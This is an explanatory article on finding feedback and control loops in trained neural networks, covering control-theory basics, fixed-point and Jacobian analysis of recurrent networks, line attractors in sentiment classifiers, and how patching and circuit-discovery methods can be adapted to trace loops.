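# Identifying feedback and control loops inside trained neural networks

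## What counts as a feedback loop in a trained network, and where can one exist?

A feedback loop is a causal path by which a variable influences its own later value. A room thermostat is the standard example. It measures the air temperature and turns on the heating if the room is colder than the set temperature. The air then warms, which changes the next measurement. Trained neural networks can also contain feedback loops, but any such loops arise as training adjusts millions or billions of weights, rather than by design. To find one, a researcher has to work backwards from the finished network, looking for a path by which a signal returns to its source and then checking whether that path holds anything steady.

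A control loop is a feedback loop that keeps some variable near a particular value despite disturbances. For the thermostat, the controlled variable is the room temperature and the setpoint is the number on the dial. A disturbance is any outside influence on the controlled variable. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois list opening doors, changes in the weather and the number of people in the house. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which summarises the first chapter of a control textbook by Åström and Murray, defines feedback more broadly, as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. The definition is deliberately broad, because many feedback loops control nothing. In a running total, for example, each new total is the old total plus the latest input. The total influences its own later value, but a disturbance that adds 1 stays in it permanently.

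### One loop in numbers

Let *y* be the room's departure from the setpoint and *d* a constant disturbance. A simple controller measures the departure and pushes back with *K* times as much:

*y* = *d* − *Ky*, and therefore *y* = *d* / (1 + *K*).

With *K* = 0.5, a push of 1 leaves a departure of 0.67, so the loop has removed a third of the disturbance. *Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) derives the general version, in which the disturbance is divided by one plus the loop gain. Loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small change. Here that factor is −0.5, but engineers usually quote it as 0.5 and account for the minus sign in the step that subtracts the measurement from the setpoint. The minus sign makes this negative feedback, which opposes a change. Reversing the sign, so that *y* = *d* + 0.5*y*, gives positive feedback, which reinforces a change,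 and the same push of 1 grows to 2.

The remaining 0.67 is expected. A controller that responds only in proportion to the present error needs some error to respond to, so a simple loop would shrink a disturbance without removing it completely. FBSwiki explains that a controller can bring the steady error to zero by also responding to the sum of past errors.

Delay also limits how much gain a loop can have, because negative feedback that is too strong for its delay amplifies the disturbance it opposes. Suppose the correction lags one step behind the measurement, as it must in any network that updates in steps. With *K* = 0.5 and a start at zero, *y* goes through 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.69 and approaches 0.67. With *K* = 2, the formula gives 0.33, but *y* goes through 1, −1, 3 and −5, and the swings keep growing.

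### Opposing a disturbance without a loop

Some mechanisms oppose a disturbance without feedback. Bechhoefer gives the example of a thermometer outside a building, which lets the heating respond to cold weather before the rooms cool down. This is feedforward compensation, which opposes a disturbance without relying on a measurement of the resulting error. It can be faster than feedback. In the furnace example in O'Reilly's *Feed-Forward Control*, a sensor on the incoming fluid lets the plant raise the fuel flow as soon as the fluid flow rises, whereas a feedback controller has to wait until the measured output has changed.

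The price is that the compensator can only cancel what its sensor measures. Say that a cold wind passes the outdoor thermometer, and that someone then opens a freezer indoors. The compensator subtracts its estimate of the wind's effect and does nothing at all about the freezer. Feedback works the other way round. As Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, points out, a negative feedback loop compensates for disturbances without having to measure them, since it responds to whatever has happened to the controlled variable. The departures that a push of 1 leaves behind are these:

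| Arrangement | Push that the outdoor sensor measures | Push that enters after the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 1 | 1 |
| Feedforward, exactly calibrated | 0 | 1 |
| Feedforward, 20 per cent too weak | 0.2 | 1 |
| Feedback with *K* = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Feedforward compensation easily outperforms this feedback loop on the disturbance the compensation was built for. An experimenter who tried only that disturbance would see strong, quick opposition and might well conclude that a control loop was at work. The right-hand column shows the difference between them.

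(The word has a second use. A "feedforward network" is one whose connections never lead back, whether or not it compensates for anything.)

### The parts of a network

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) write the update as *h*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*h*ₜ, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the current input and *F* is the function the network has learned. They contrast such dynamical networks with static ones, which map an input to an output and keep nothing for the next input.

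Transformers, the architecture behind current chat assistants, have a different layout. A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token's position a vector of its own. This vector is the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the stream in two stages:

*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*), then *h*ₙₑₓₜ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

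The attention stage contains several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how relevant other positions are to the current one and brings over a weighted mixture of information from them. In the models discussed here, heads draw on the current and earlier positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at the current position alone, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. Every stage adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the stream at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus the contributions of all components below. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this additive flow central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of individual parts.

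LayerNorm complicates the sum. It subtracts a vector's mean and divides by the vector's spread, and many models apply it to the copy of the stream that each attention or MLP stage takes as input. If every entry in the stream doubles, the spread doubles too, so the next stage receives the same input as before. LayerNorm thus cancels an overall change of scale without a return path. A large change to one contribution to the sum also alters the scale at which later stages receive all the others.

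After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and a long answer takes hundreds or thousands of them.

### Why a single pass has no cycle

Within one pass, no causal path through an ordinary transformer returns to its starting point. Each attention or MLP stage takes its input from below and adds its output above, so a path can only move upward. Researchers who map the components therefore draw a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows in which no route leads back to where it began. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues take attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes and the possible pathways through the residual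 stream as the arrows. There are many arrows because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, any component's output can influence any component downstream, adjacent or not.

A component in layer 20 cannot affect one in layer 5 during the same forward pass, although both use the shared stream. Layer 5 has finished by the time layer 20 adds to the stream, and the stream at layer 20 has a different value from the one layer 5 read. *Turbo Connection (2026)*, which proposes extra downward connections for transformers, considers feeding a token's upper layers into that same token's lower layers but rejects the idea because the lower layers would need a result that does not exist until they have run. Resolving this circular dependency would require running the stack again.

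*Critical Organization of p-Adic Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical study of idealised networks with a continuum of neurons, classes a network as recurrent if there is no way to sort its neurons into ordered layers so that every connection runs to a later layer. It shows that a feedforward network of this idealised kind has at most one consistent state for a given input, however large its weights are. A switch or memory cell needs two stable states for the same input, so it requires a loop.

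Defining feedback as a cycle in a graph is complicated by the fact that any loop that runs for a finite time can also be drawn as a chain. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) shows the standard construction, called unrolling, which copies every neuron of a recurrent network once per time step and turns the cycle into a stack of layers with arrows running one way. An unrolled recurrent network still counts as containing feedback because all the copies share one set of weights. The chain can therefore be folded back into a small diagram with a real cycle, in which the same variable passes through the same operation repeatedly. An ordinary transformer's layers each have their own weights, so layer 20 performs a different operation from layer 5, and the architecture gives no basis for folding the stack into a cycle. Training might still produce layers that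 undo one another's effects, and later layers do sometimes offset part of the effect of removing an earlier component (self-repair), but no signal travels back to the removed component.

### Four places where a signal can return

That leaves four routes by which a network's activity can affect the part that produced it: the hidden state carried over time, layers that run repeatedly, the model's own output text, and the environment an agent acts in.

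The clearest place to find a feedback loop is the hidden state of a recurrent network. If the network has a single unit whose weight onto itself is −0.5 and whose input is always 1, its update is *h*ₜ₊₁ = 1 − 0.5*h*ₜ. This is the same update as the lagging thermostat above, and it also settles at 0.67. A real hidden state has hundreds of entries that influence one another through nonlinear functions, so a loop may run through many entries at once, in which case no single weight gives its gain.

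Repeated layers create a loop in depth. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before producing its output, so the block's output becomes its own next input. Al Mubasher and Awad describe a related family of models that define the internal state *z* as a solution to *z* = *F*(*z*, *x*) instead of using a set number of steps. The equation *y* = *d* − *Ky* is a simple example.

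An ordinary language model has neither of these, but it does receive its own output. Each generated token enters the bottom of the stack on the next pass, so a feature of the text so far, such as its length or tone, can shape the tokens that extend it. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, identify the generated token as the only path from deep layers back to shallow ones, and calculate that with a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most about 17 bits. Attention lets later positions use vectors computed for earlier ones, but this information also moves only upwards through the stack, and in standard generation the earlier vectors don't change once computed. The loop therefore has to pass through the generated text, which anyone can read.

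A wider return path can let a network solve longer problems without adding depth. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to follow a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and report the final order in one pass. Even with eight times the standard training, the ordinary version solved sequences of only up to 6 rearrangements and fell to chance from 12 onwards. A network of the same depth, trained for just as long but with its whole output distribution fed back at every step, solved every length up to 16, the longest in its training. The networks had only about 2 million parameters, and the task was an artificial one chosen to expose the ordinary version's weakness. In that setting, the return path and the small layer that receives its signal together account for the gap.

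The last kind of loop runs through the environment. When a network steers a vehicle or plays a game, its action changes the world, and the changed world supplies the next observation. The network itself may be entirely static. A fixed rule that turns "too far left" into "steer right" needs no memory or internal cycle, because the vehicle's new position shapes the next input. The controlled variable may then lie outside the network. Perceptual control theory, a school of psychology that Moore extends to robots, holds that organisms control what they perceive and vary their actions to do so. A driver's hands move with every gust of wind, while the view of the lane stays much the same. Someone studying only the hands, or only a network's steering outputs, would see the variation but miss the stable view it maintains.

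One system can contain several of these loops. A recurrent network that acts in a game has one loop through its hidden state and another through the game environment, and a language model that calls software tools has one through its own text and another through the tools' outputs.

### The loop that trains the network

Training is a feedback process. In gradient descent, the usual method, a program measures the network's error on some examples, works out how each weight affected the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The new weights produce new errors, and the cycle repeats. This loop acts on the weights and normally stops before anyone uses the network. The loops discussed here act on the network's changing activity while the weights stay fixed. Al Mubasher and Awad also insist on separating the two, because networks trained with quite different learning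 rules can have identical dynamics when they run.

Backpropagation and reinforcement learning from human feedback are used in training and, despite their names, do not create a cycle within a single pass of a transformer. Backpropagation sends derivatives backwards through the layers to update the weights, which does not happen when the network answers a question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the weights in response to people's ratings.

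### Why anyone looks for these loops

Feedback loops matter in practice because a regulated quantity resists edits. Researchers often try to change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal activity. If the quantity they change is in a loop like the one above, the loop will have cancelled a third of the change by the time it settles, and a stronger loop would cancel more. The edit may then look weak or badly aimed when the real problem is that the loop is counteracting it.

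Loops also distort the results of the field's most common experiment, removing a part to see what breaks. If two heaters share a thermostat and one is disconnected, the other runs longer and the room stays about as warm, so the first heater seems to have done nothing. Barez and colleagues caution that even a correctly located and causally tested mechanism may not give reliable control over the behaviour, and they list self-repair, also called the hydra effect, among the reasons. Self-repair can happen without a loop, so an edit that has less effect than expected is weak evidence for one. Barez and colleagues also observe that most current methods for tracing a model's computation cover how it produces one specific token, but a loop that runs through the model's text takes at least two.

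## How do fixed points and linearisation reveal a loop?

A recurrent network always contains a loop, because its hidden state feeds into its own next value. It is harder to find out which patterns of activity the loop sustains, which it cancels, and how quickly. Researchers can rarely tell this from individual weights, so they look for fixed points, which are states the network would stay in, and work out what happens after a small push away from them. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this idea from dynamical systems theory into a routine for trained networks, which later studies still follow.

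### Searching for states that stand still

The routine has five steps.

1. Write the network's update as *h*′ = *F*(*h*, *x*), where *h* is the hidden state and *x* the input. Hold *x* constant, often at zero.
2. Define *q*(*h*) = |*h* − *F*(*h*, *x*)|², the squared distance that one update would move the state. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else.
3. Run the network on its task, record the states it visits, and pick many of them as starting points.
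4. From each start, let an optimisation program adjust *h*, with the weights left alone, until *q* stops falling. Merge duplicate solutions and keep those with *q* below a small threshold.
5. At each solution, compute the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives of *F* with respect to *h*) and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

Running a network until it settles misses some fixed points. Consider a single unit with the update *h*′ = tanh(2*h* + *x*), where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With *x* = 0, the unit has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. Running it will find the outer two, which are attractors, but almost never the one at 0, because a small departure from 0 roughly doubles at each step. Minimising *q* from a start of 0.3 converges to 0.

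Larger networks also have saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. Running a network forwards finds its attractors, and running it backwards finds points that repel in every direction, but neither finds saddles. Looped language models have fixed points in the same sense, with the repeated block of layers as *F*.

The threshold in step 4 matters because the search can stall at points where *q* is small but not zero. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) searches from six starting states for each of the two rhythms it examines, and accepts a solution only if *q* is below 10⁻¹⁰. Sussillo and Barak also keep some of the points where *q* is small but not zero, which they call slow points. They argue that if the state barely drifts during a task, the network can use a slow point much as it would use a true fixed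 point. The search can miss fixed points far from its starting states, so a short list of solutions does not prove that no others exist.

### Reading the Jacobian

Each entry of the Jacobian gives the effect of a small change in one unit on another unit one step later. An eigenvector is a pattern of activity that one update multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue, which is therefore the loop gain for that pattern. A small departure from the fixed point in that pattern shrinks if the eigenvalue's absolute value is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A negative eigenvalue makes the departure change sign at every step, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes it oscillate.

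Two units are enough to show how a loop appears in these numbers. Let each unit have a weight of 0.4 onto itself and 0.5 onto the other:

*h*₁′ = 0.4*h*₁ + 0.5*h*₂ and *h*₂′ = 0.5*h*₁ + 0.4*h*₂.

If both units change by the same amount, each receives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 times that change, so one eigenvalue is 0.9. If they change by equal amounts in opposite directions, each receives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 times its own change, so the other eigenvalue is −0.1. A push of 1 on the first unit alone is a mixture of the two patterns. The units are at 0.40 and 0.50 after one step and at 0.41 and 0.40 after two. After that, both shrink by about a tenth per step.

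An eigenvalue λ has a time constant τ = 1/|ln|λ||, the number of steps in which a shrinking departure from the fixed point falls to about 37 per cent of its size. For λ = 0.9, τ is about 9.5 steps. Cutting the two weights that connect the units to each other leaves both eigenvalues at 0.4 and τ at about 1.1 steps, so the loop between the units accounts for most of the network's memory.

The mutual loop is positive feedback, but it is too weak to make the state grow without limit. Adding 1 to both units at every step makes them settle at 10 each, compared with 1.67 if the mutual weights are cut. The state returns to zero after a single push, but this doesn't show that the loop opposes disturbances.

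### Amplification without a mutual loop

Now suppose each unit has a weight of 0.5 onto itself, and the second unit drives the first with a weight of 4, but the first has no connection to the second. The rows of the Jacobian are (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5). A push of 1 on the second unit becomes 4 in the first unit one step later. Over the next three steps the first unit's values are 4, 3 and 2, and it then fades. A push on the first unit never reaches the second, so amplification alone does not prove feedback between units, although someone who saw only this surge might well infer that the units were exciting each other.

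The eigenvalues are a better guide. For two units with equal self-weights *a* and mutual weights *b* and *c*, they are *a* ± √(*bc*). The product *bc* is the gain of the round trip from one unit to the other and back, so if either weight is zero, the other has no effect on the eigenvalues. The largest singular value, by contrast, is the greatest factor by which one update can amplify a perturbation, and it also depends on one-way connections.

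| Self-weights | Mutual weights | Eigenvalues | Slowest time constant, in steps | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and −0.1 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | none | 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 one way, nothing back | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.06 |
| 0.5 | 4 one way, 0.05 back | 0.95 and 0.05 | 18.4 | 4.06 |

The last two rows have the same largest singular value to two decimal places, yet a return weight of only 0.05 makes the memory about thirteen times as long.

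A matrix is non-normal if it lacks a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, as the one-way network's matrix does. Trained networks can be strongly non-normal. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, analysed the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that processes a single image over 50 internal steps, called ticks. At its fixed points, the spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue) had a median of 0.15, so every pattern eventually decays quickly. The largest singular value nevertheless had a median of 3.2 and reached 74.

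Hannagan identifies this combination with balanced amplification, which Murphy and Miller described in 2009. In balanced amplification, one pattern of activity drives the next along a hidden one-way chain. Each pattern is spread over many neurons, so the neurons may still have connections in both directions. Training strengthened the effect. The ratio of the largest singular value to the spectral radius was about 23 in the trained network, compared with about 7 in a version whose recurrent part was untrained. Hannagan leaves open whether or how the network uses this effect.

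### How far the linear picture holds

A Jacobian describes the network only near the state where it is evaluated. In the tanh unit, the same weight of 2 produces a loop gain of 2 at *h* = 0 but only 0.17 at the outer fixed points, where tanh is nearly flat.

The usual justification for trusting the linear approximation is the Hartman-Grobman theorem, which Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) cite in support of the method in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*. The theorem applies to hyperbolic fixed points, which for a network that updates in steps means that no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly 1. Close to such a point, the network behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation, so if the approximation returns to the point, the network does too. The theorem does not specify how close the network must be, or guarantee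 that the two will match numerically.

The theorem does not apply when an eigenvalue is exactly 1. For example, the updates *h*′ = *h* − *h*³ and *h*′ = *h* + *h*³ both have a derivative of 1 at zero, but starting from 0.1, the first moves slowly toward zero and the second moves slowly away from it. This gap matters because a network that has to remember a quantity for a long time needs an eigenvalue near 1, although Smith and colleagues say the gap has not caused major trouble in practice.

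In one test of their method on a simple task, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three signs. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to keep the sign of the latest pulse. A search starting from 600 states the network had visited found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three signs. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

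They then varied the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle, until it crossed to a new memory. Weaker pulses died away and left the stored signs unchanged. This experiment is stronger evidence than the map of fixed points alone because it shows the network using a saddle to switch between memories.

A second network, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies set by a steady input. For each frequency, there was a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation with only two unstable directions. The eigenvalues of the linearisation at that point predicted the frequency accurately, even though the state circled far from any fixed point, where a linear description can be inaccurate. These fixed points existed only while the matching input was on, so a search at zero input would not have found them.

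### Line attractors in text classifiers

A line attractor is a row of fixed points. Across the line, eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, so a push dies away. Along the line, there is an eigenvalue of about 1, so a push moves the state to a neighbouring fixed point, where it stays. The position on the line can store a number, such as a running total. The loop keeps the state on the line but does not correct its position there, so the stored number is not a controlled variable.

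Trained networks usually build an approximation of this. Sussillo and Barak trained one network to report the average of its last two input pulses, which means storing two numbers. The network formed a sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points in it. Its state took about 1,000 simulated seconds to drift noticeably along the sheet, while a trial lasted about 30 seconds. A search that kept only exact fixed points would have missed most of the sheet that stores the two numbers.

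The best-known example in language is *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to judge whether a review is positive or negative, using Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. One kind was plain, and the other three had gates that control what the hidden state keeps. For each architecture, the team found about 500 approximate fixed points, with zero input and *q* below 10⁻⁸.

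The most fully described example is an LSTM, a type of gated network, trained on Yelp reviews. Its fixed points lay along a curve, and two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in its hidden state. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve and words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. When the researchers started the network in a randomly chosen state it had visited before and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

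The Jacobian's eigenvectors show how the network keeps count. For each eigenvalue, the left eigenvector determines how strongly a given word drives the corresponding pattern, and the right eigenvector gives the direction the state then moves. For the slowest pattern, the left eigenvector separated positive from negative words and the right one pointed along the line. This pattern had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the slowest pattern would still hold about 84 per cent of the first word's contribution, and the next two about 17 per cent.

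The same arrangement appeared in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset, although the networks had different weights and equations. The plain network trained on Yelp was an exception, with an unstable oscillation. The task may explain much of this agreement, since the count of positive and negative words is a good guide to a review's sentiment. On IMDB, a model that ignored word order scored 88.5 per cent and beat all four recurrent networks.

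Maheswaranathan and colleagues also measured how closely the linear approximation matched the LSTM. Linearising around the nearest fixed point gave an error of about 10 per cent for a single step. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model that they trained from scratch came within about 3 per cent of the LSTM's accuracy, so the linearised network probably did worse because of approximation error rather than because the task requires nonlinearity.

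### What the line left out

To handle "not bad", a network must do more than keep a running total of good and bad words. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that shuffling the words of each review reduced a network's accuracy by about 4 per cent, so the network must have been using word order. To find out how, they computed a second Jacobian, with respect to the input, which gives the effect of the next word on the hidden state. They then measured how much this Jacobian changed after each of the 10,000 most common words.

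Words such as "not", "never" and "definitely" changed it most. Each pushed the state off the line, and it took 5 to 10 steps to return. In the meantime, the next word had an unusual effect. After "not", for example, a negative word pushed the state towards the positive end. Two directions captured 96.2 per cent of the variation in these displacements. Adding modifiers of this kind to a simple word-counting model recovered more than 90 per cent of the recurrent network's advantage over it.

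The return to the line is part of the computation because it determines how many words "not" applies to. Someone who looked only at the slowest eigenvalues, or at the directions in which the state varies most, would have missed it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found these displacements by measuring the network's sensitivity to words away from its fixed points.

Later work extended the line attractor to more dimensions and found exceptions. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) summarises earlier findings that a classifier with *N* categories generally stores its evidence on an attractor of *N* − 1 dimensions, so two categories need a line and three need a triangle. The paper's own networks, which sorted requests to a voice assistant into seven kinds, did not follow this pattern,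 and the number of attractors and saddles depended on the type and size of the network. A 2026 sequel by the same researchers, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, studied a set of airline queries in which one category makes up about 74 per cent of the examples, and found that the hidden states for rare categories no longer formed clean clusters.

In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained networks to answer several yes-or-no questions at once about a point, given only noisy observations of it. The networks stored their estimate of the point's two coordinates on a two-dimensional attractor.

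A network can accumulate evidence without a line attractor. In one common task, a network receives two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one to add up. Networks trained on this task usually develop two line attractors, one for each cue. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports a solution in which activity does not run along slow or fixed points. That network's fixed points were unstable and oscillatory, and the network did not use them to store the sum, at least not directly. So even if several networks trained on a task have line attractors, another may not.

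### When the input keeps moving the state

The search holds the input constant, but in use a network receives a new input at almost every step. The fixed points move with the input and can disappear. With *x* = 1, the tanh unit described earlier loses its lower attractor and keeps a single fixed point at about 0.99. Suppose the unit starts at −0.96 and the input alternates between 1 and −1. The state then swings between about −0.75 and −0.99 indefinitely and never goes near 0.99, even though that is the only fixed point whenever the input is 1.

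Sussillo and Barak left inputs that change over time to an extension of their method. Such inputs were less of a problem for the sentiment networks, because the average word vector was very close to zero, and linearising around it instead of around zero did not change the results. This may not hold for networks with large or persistent inputs.

Hannagan's study shows that the state can be far from a fixed point that strongly attracts it. To define a fixed point for each tick, he froze the image features, the recent inputs to each neuron, and the network's record of which neurons had been active together. The state then converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. In the running network, this stored information changes at every tick, and the fixed point moves with it. On average, the state was 41.4 units from the current fixed point but only 5.9 from the previous one, so it trailed one tick behind.

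The network also builds that record from its own activity, and the record affects later activity. A Jacobian taken with the record frozen leaves out this feedback path. The attraction that the Jacobian does capture is not good evidence of learning, because untrained versions of the network also had attracting fixed points throughout.

A switching linear dynamical system describes a complicated trajectory with several linear rules, switching between them as the state moves. Ordinary fixed-point analysis produces one linear rule for each fixed point but does not determine which to use at a given state. Researchers usually choose the rule from the nearest fixed point and predict only one step ahead.

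Smith and colleagues used a second network to choose the point around which to linearise the recurrent network, given its current state. They trained both networks together, with one penalty if the chosen point was not a fixed point and another if the linear model's state strayed from the recurrent network's. On a version of the three-sign memory task, and on the task with two signals and a cue, the switching model could run through whole trials. Its error was much smaller than the standard method's, even though the standard method only had to predict one step at a time from the true state.

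The switching model still approximates the effect of inputs linearly around one reference input, and Smith and colleagues expect it to fail on any network whose dynamics do not reduce to moves between linearised regions. Training the switching model and the network together can also alter the network. When they started joint training from the weights of a network that had already learned the memory task, its fixed points changed into a different arrangement that was easier to linearise. This is useful for building a readable network, but it is a serious drawback for finding out how an existing one works.

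## How do causal interventions and circuit discovery trace a loop?

Fixed-point analysis gives the loop gain for a pattern of activity, but the pattern can spread over hundreds of units, and researchers cannot tell from its eigenvalue which connections carry the signal back. To find those connections, they change one internal value while the network runs and measure the effects downstream. Circuit discovery automates these experiments to search for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The standard algorithms assume a graph without cycles, so they do not work directly on a loop.

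### Ablation and patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, an average or an unrelated value. The choice of replacement matters. If a component normally outputs about 3, setting it to zero removes both its response to the input and a constant that later layers may rely on.

Activation patching instead uses a value that the component takes on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) sets out the procedure:

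1. Run the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with a name changed.
2. Store the chosen component's activation from each run.
3. Insert one stored activation into the other run, and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Compare the output with that of the unpatched run.

Inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the usual score for the second test:

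recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Each term measures behaviour, such as how much higher the model scores the right name than a wrong one. If that difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the recovery is 0.75. Asiaee's version limits scores to the range from 0 to 1. This makes averages easier to handle, but it would hide an overshoot or a reversal, either of which could indicate delayed negative feedback.

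A patched activation normally affects everything downstream, so the result does not show which path the effect took. Path patching restricts the effect to chosen paths. *Towards Universality* (2024) describes a version with three passes. The first two record the activations on the clean and corrupted inputs. In the third, the researcher inserts the corrupted value at the start of the chosen path, recomputes the components along that path, and keeps everything else at its clean value.

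All these tests can miss a component that has a backup. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) mentions this problem among the counter-intuitive results of patching.

### Algorithms that search for a circuit

Researchers found the first circuits by hand, guessing which components mattered and testing each guess. Automated Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) replaced the guesses with a systematic search. It works roughly as follows:

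1. Draw the components as nodes and the connections between them as edges.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each edge, replace the value it carries with the value from a corrupted run.
3. Measure how far the output distribution moves from that of the full network.
4. If the change adds less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. When no edges remain to test, the surviving ones are the circuit.

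ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also names computing time as a drawback of testing components one at a time.

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches at once. It treats the network as linear and multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score changes with that activation:

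estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient at the clean activation.

According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), the version that scores edges needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, while patching each edge would take thousands of passes.

The estimate can be badly wrong if a component is saturated. Suppose the output is tanh(*z*), and *z* is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching *z* lowers the output by 0.995, but the gradient at 3 is about 0.01, so the estimate is only 0.03. A variant with integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. With five evenly spaced points, its estimate is 0.995. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses this variant because it is more accurate.

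*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared plain edge attribution patching with ACDC on three tasks for which earlier studies had proposed circuits. Attribution patching recovered those circuits better on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. Researchers had found the circuits through similar experiments, so the comparison measures agreement with earlier work and cannot show that either method finds the whole mechanism.

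An attribution graph describes how a model processes a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a substitute whose units are easier to interpret, and freeze the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. They calculate how much each active unit contributes directly to each later one, and keep the paths that contribute most to the output. Freezing attention allows the contributions to be summed, but the graph then omits any effect that works by changing where the model attends.

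### Turning a loop into a graph the algorithms can use

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a circuit as a directed acyclic graph. This definition suits transformers, since a single pass has no cycles, but it is an obstacle to tracing a loop. ACDC works backwards from the last node, and a loop has no last node. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, explains that the usual theory of causal graphs also depends on order. The theory's rules for reading independence off a graph, solving the equations one after another and representing an intervention all assume that no path returns to its start.

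The usual remedy is to add time. Kalinin argues that in physical systems where influence takes time to travel, a cycle among variables at one instant appears only because the diagram has left time out. Unrolling a recurrent network puts time back in. A search for a loop can then proceed in five steps:

1. Unroll the network, with one copy of every component for each time step.
2. Score the connections between the copies by patching or attribution.
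3. Merge the copies that share weights, so that each connection has a single entry again.
4. Look for a path in the merged graph that leads from a component back to itself.
5. Cut only the return connection, at every step, and rerun the network with the same disturbance.

Steps 1 and 2 are published methods. Step 3 has at least a partial precedent in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, which adds up each edge's score across text positions in Mamba, a language model that carries a recurrent state in each layer. Step 4 is an ordinary graph search, and step 5 amounts to path patching repeated over time. The sequence as a whole has not been validated by tests comparable to those run on ACDC.

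Step 2 takes a lot of compute without attribution. A recurrent network of 100 fully connected units has 10,000 connections, and unrolling it over 50 steps produces 490,000 edges. ACDC would need a forward pass for each edge.

Merging can also hide important connections or create false loops. If a connection's score is +0.3 at one step and −0.3 at another, adding them cancels them out and makes the connection look unimportant, so it is safer to add absolute values. If one unit, *X*, influences another, *Y*, only early in a sequence, and *Y* influences *X* only on other inputs, the merged graph contains a cycle that no signal ever completes. The researcher therefore has to check in the unrolled graph that a change in *X* travels through *Y* and reaches *X* again within the same run.

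Tracing a loop starts with choosing the nodes. If the whole hidden state is one node, every recurrent network has a loop from that node to itself, so finding that loop adds no information. The nodes have to be units, groups of units or directions in the hidden state.

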